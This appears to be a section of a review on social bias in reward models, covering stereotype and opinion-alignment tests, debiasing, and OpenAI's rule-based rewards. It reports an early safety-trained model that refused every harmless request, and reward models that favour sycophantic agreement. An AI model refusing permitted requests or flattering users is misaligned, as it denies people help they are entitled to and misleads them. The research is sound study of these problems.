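Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested for social stereotypes more directly. Their 27 models comprised 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO model's implied reward for a response depends on how much training raised its probability. The researchers examined five of the dedicated reward models in depth.

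One test used 2,123 pairs from StereoSet, a dataset in which a short context has a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, the choice is between calling him a pacifist and calling him a probable terrorist. The researchers measured the log-odds of preferring the anti-stereotypical version, so 0 means no preference. The table shows Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model built from Llama, with the log-odds converted to percentages in the last column:

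| Stereotypes about | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 0.416 | 60% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral because opposite tendencies cancel out. All five models favoured gender stereotypes, but four of the five favoured anti-stereotypes about race. In the larger group, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models also significantly preferred gender stereotypes, and none significantly preferred the reverse. For race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

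A reward model's rank on RewardBench is a poor guide to whether it avoids gender stereotypes. Across the 24 models with a RewardBench score, higher rank correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes at .56 but with avoiding gender stereotypes at −.37. The negative correlation doesn't establish that higher-ranked models are more sexist, because it could be due to chance (p = .07) and comes largely from mixing two types of model, since the DPO models were nearly neutral on gender. Among the 13 dedicated reward models with a score, the gender correlation was .18, also not significant.

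The correlation for race disappeared when the researchers compared models only within the same base family. This fits the finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. However, newer models also tend to be larger and to share preference data, so the base model may not be the only cause.

The results depend heavily on the test. ArmoRM-8B scored sentences with "he" and "she" almost equally on WinoGender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, but preferred the stereotype in two thirds of StereoSet's gender pairs. InternLM2-7B appeared to put avoiding stereotypes ahead of coherence, preferring an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, it did so in only about 13%. Anyone who reports such a result should therefore try several wordings of the prompt.

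Ghazaryan and Dönmez also measured how often the five models preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Four of them were least accurate on discrimination, one of five risk categories, scoring 76% to 86%, compared with 91% to 96% on requests for hazardous information. A general safety score can hide a weakness on discrimination, the category closest to toxicity classification.

### Whose opinions receive high rewards

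Many questions have no stereotypical or correct answer, and there a reward model may still favour some people's views. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models, mostly in late 2024, on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into shares that add up to 1:

share of answer c = e^(r(c)) / Σ e^(r(answer)), summed over all the answers

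She then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A group's alignment score is 1 if the two distributions match exactly and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, the best scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. But the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly improved its match with that group.

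The agreement between models may partly reflect the method. The pairwise loss uses differences between rewards, so the size of those differences affects the shares. Rewards of 1 and 0 for two answers give shares of 73% and 27%, while rewards of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7%, though the preferred answer is the same in both cases. A model with small reward differences will therefore produce nearly equal shares and match groups whose members disagree, whatever opinions it rewards. Checking how often each model's highest-scoring answer is also a group's most common answer would avoid this problem.

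Elle also found stereotypes in some of the models' preferences, but these varied between models. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

### Written rules and a language model as grader

One way to deal with such biases is to repair the reward model after training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, subtracted a direction from the final vectors of five reward models, much as SentDebias does. This reduced preferences related to length and confident wording, but it didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. They expect some properties, including fairness, to be too complex for this method, though they didn't test bias against groups.

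Another approach is to state the desired behaviour in rules instead of leaving the reward model to infer it from comparisons. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed such a method at OpenAI. They divided the rules into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model, the grader, reads the response and estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

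R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i φ_i

Here R_rm comes from an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, φ_i is the probability the grader assigns to statement i, and w_i is the statement's weight. If refusing a harmless request has a weight of −2 and the grader assigns a 90% probability that a response does so, the response loses 1.8 points.

To set the weights, the team had a language model write four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The rules determined the right order. For a better response a and a worse response b, the loss is

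max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

The researchers then rated the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
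| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules kept most of the safety gained from human comparisons while avoiding most of the unnecessary refusals. They also depend less on annotators' own assumptions. In one of the team's experiments, some annotators favoured responses that gave people at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which would be useless outside the United States.

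The method also avoids shortcuts caused by unbalanced comparisons. The team's first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the test set. In those data, refusals were preferred three times as often as they were rejected, so the reward model learned to score them almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. With rules, the grader can penalise needless refusals even if they were rare in the comparisons.

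But three other sources of bias remain:

- The ordinary reward model is still part of the total, so any preference it has for WME or for certain values remains unless a rule outweighs it.
- The grader is a language model with biases of its own. Mu and colleagues warn that moving safety judgements from people to language models could magnify those biases. Chance and Chang's tests with reclaimed slurs show that a clearly written rule doesn't guarantee a correct judgement.
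- A moderation classifier helped select the safety prompts, and automatic labels determined whether the right response was to refuse. People disagreed with about 10% of the labels that called for a firm refusal. If a harmless question about gay people receives such a label, the rules reward the model for refusing to answer it.

The grader's accuracy also depends on its size. The smallest grader was right on 44% of the hand-labelled responses and the largest on 94%. The team's tests covered unsafe content, refusals and general ability, but not differences between dialects or groups. A developer could measure these differences by giving the grader matched responses in AAE and WME, or about different groups, and comparing its probabilities for each statement.

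According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic and Google train a reward model on a language model's preferences, while OpenAI's method uses a language model grader's judgements directly in the reward. Training a separate reward model brings back the risk that it learns shortcuts from unbalanced comparisons, even if every judgement is correct.

### From the reward model to the trained model

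The studies of dialect, values, stereotypes and opinions all tested reward models, and none trained a language model on the rewards. They show that reward models have biases that could do harm, but not that these biases carry over to the chatbots people use.

There is evidence that other patterns in preference data carry over to the trained policy. The refusals in OpenAI's first experiment passed from the comparisons through the reward model to the policy. Hahm and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a verbal habit that appeared mostly in its better responses, and after training on the resulting preferences, the habit appeared in almost all of its responses. However, both patterns were very strong, and the second was already present in the policy before reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from either result how much of a moderate bias against a dialect would carry over.

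Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, studied trained language models and found that current alignment procedures create disparities between English dialects. But these procedures can include several stages of training, and some use no separate reward model, so the finding doesn't show that a biased reward model caused the disparities.

Mathematically, some biases should carry over to the policy more easily than others. An equal penalty on every response to an AAE prompt would have no effect, for the reason given in the previous section. A preference for WME responses can change the policy only if the policy sometimes writes in AAE. Misranking responses to AAE prompts is more likely to do damage, because it rewards the policy for worse answers, but only if AAE is common enough in the training prompts.

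Researchers could test these predictions. Christian and colleagues have published their reward models, so another team could train two copies of the same language model, one with the Llama-based rewards and one with the Gemma-based rewards, and compare their answers. For dialect, a team could train two reward models on the same comparisons, except that AAE speakers would rewrite some of the comparisons in AAE for one of the models. The team could then train a policy on each reward model and ask AAE speakers to rate both policies' answers to questions the speakers had written themselves.
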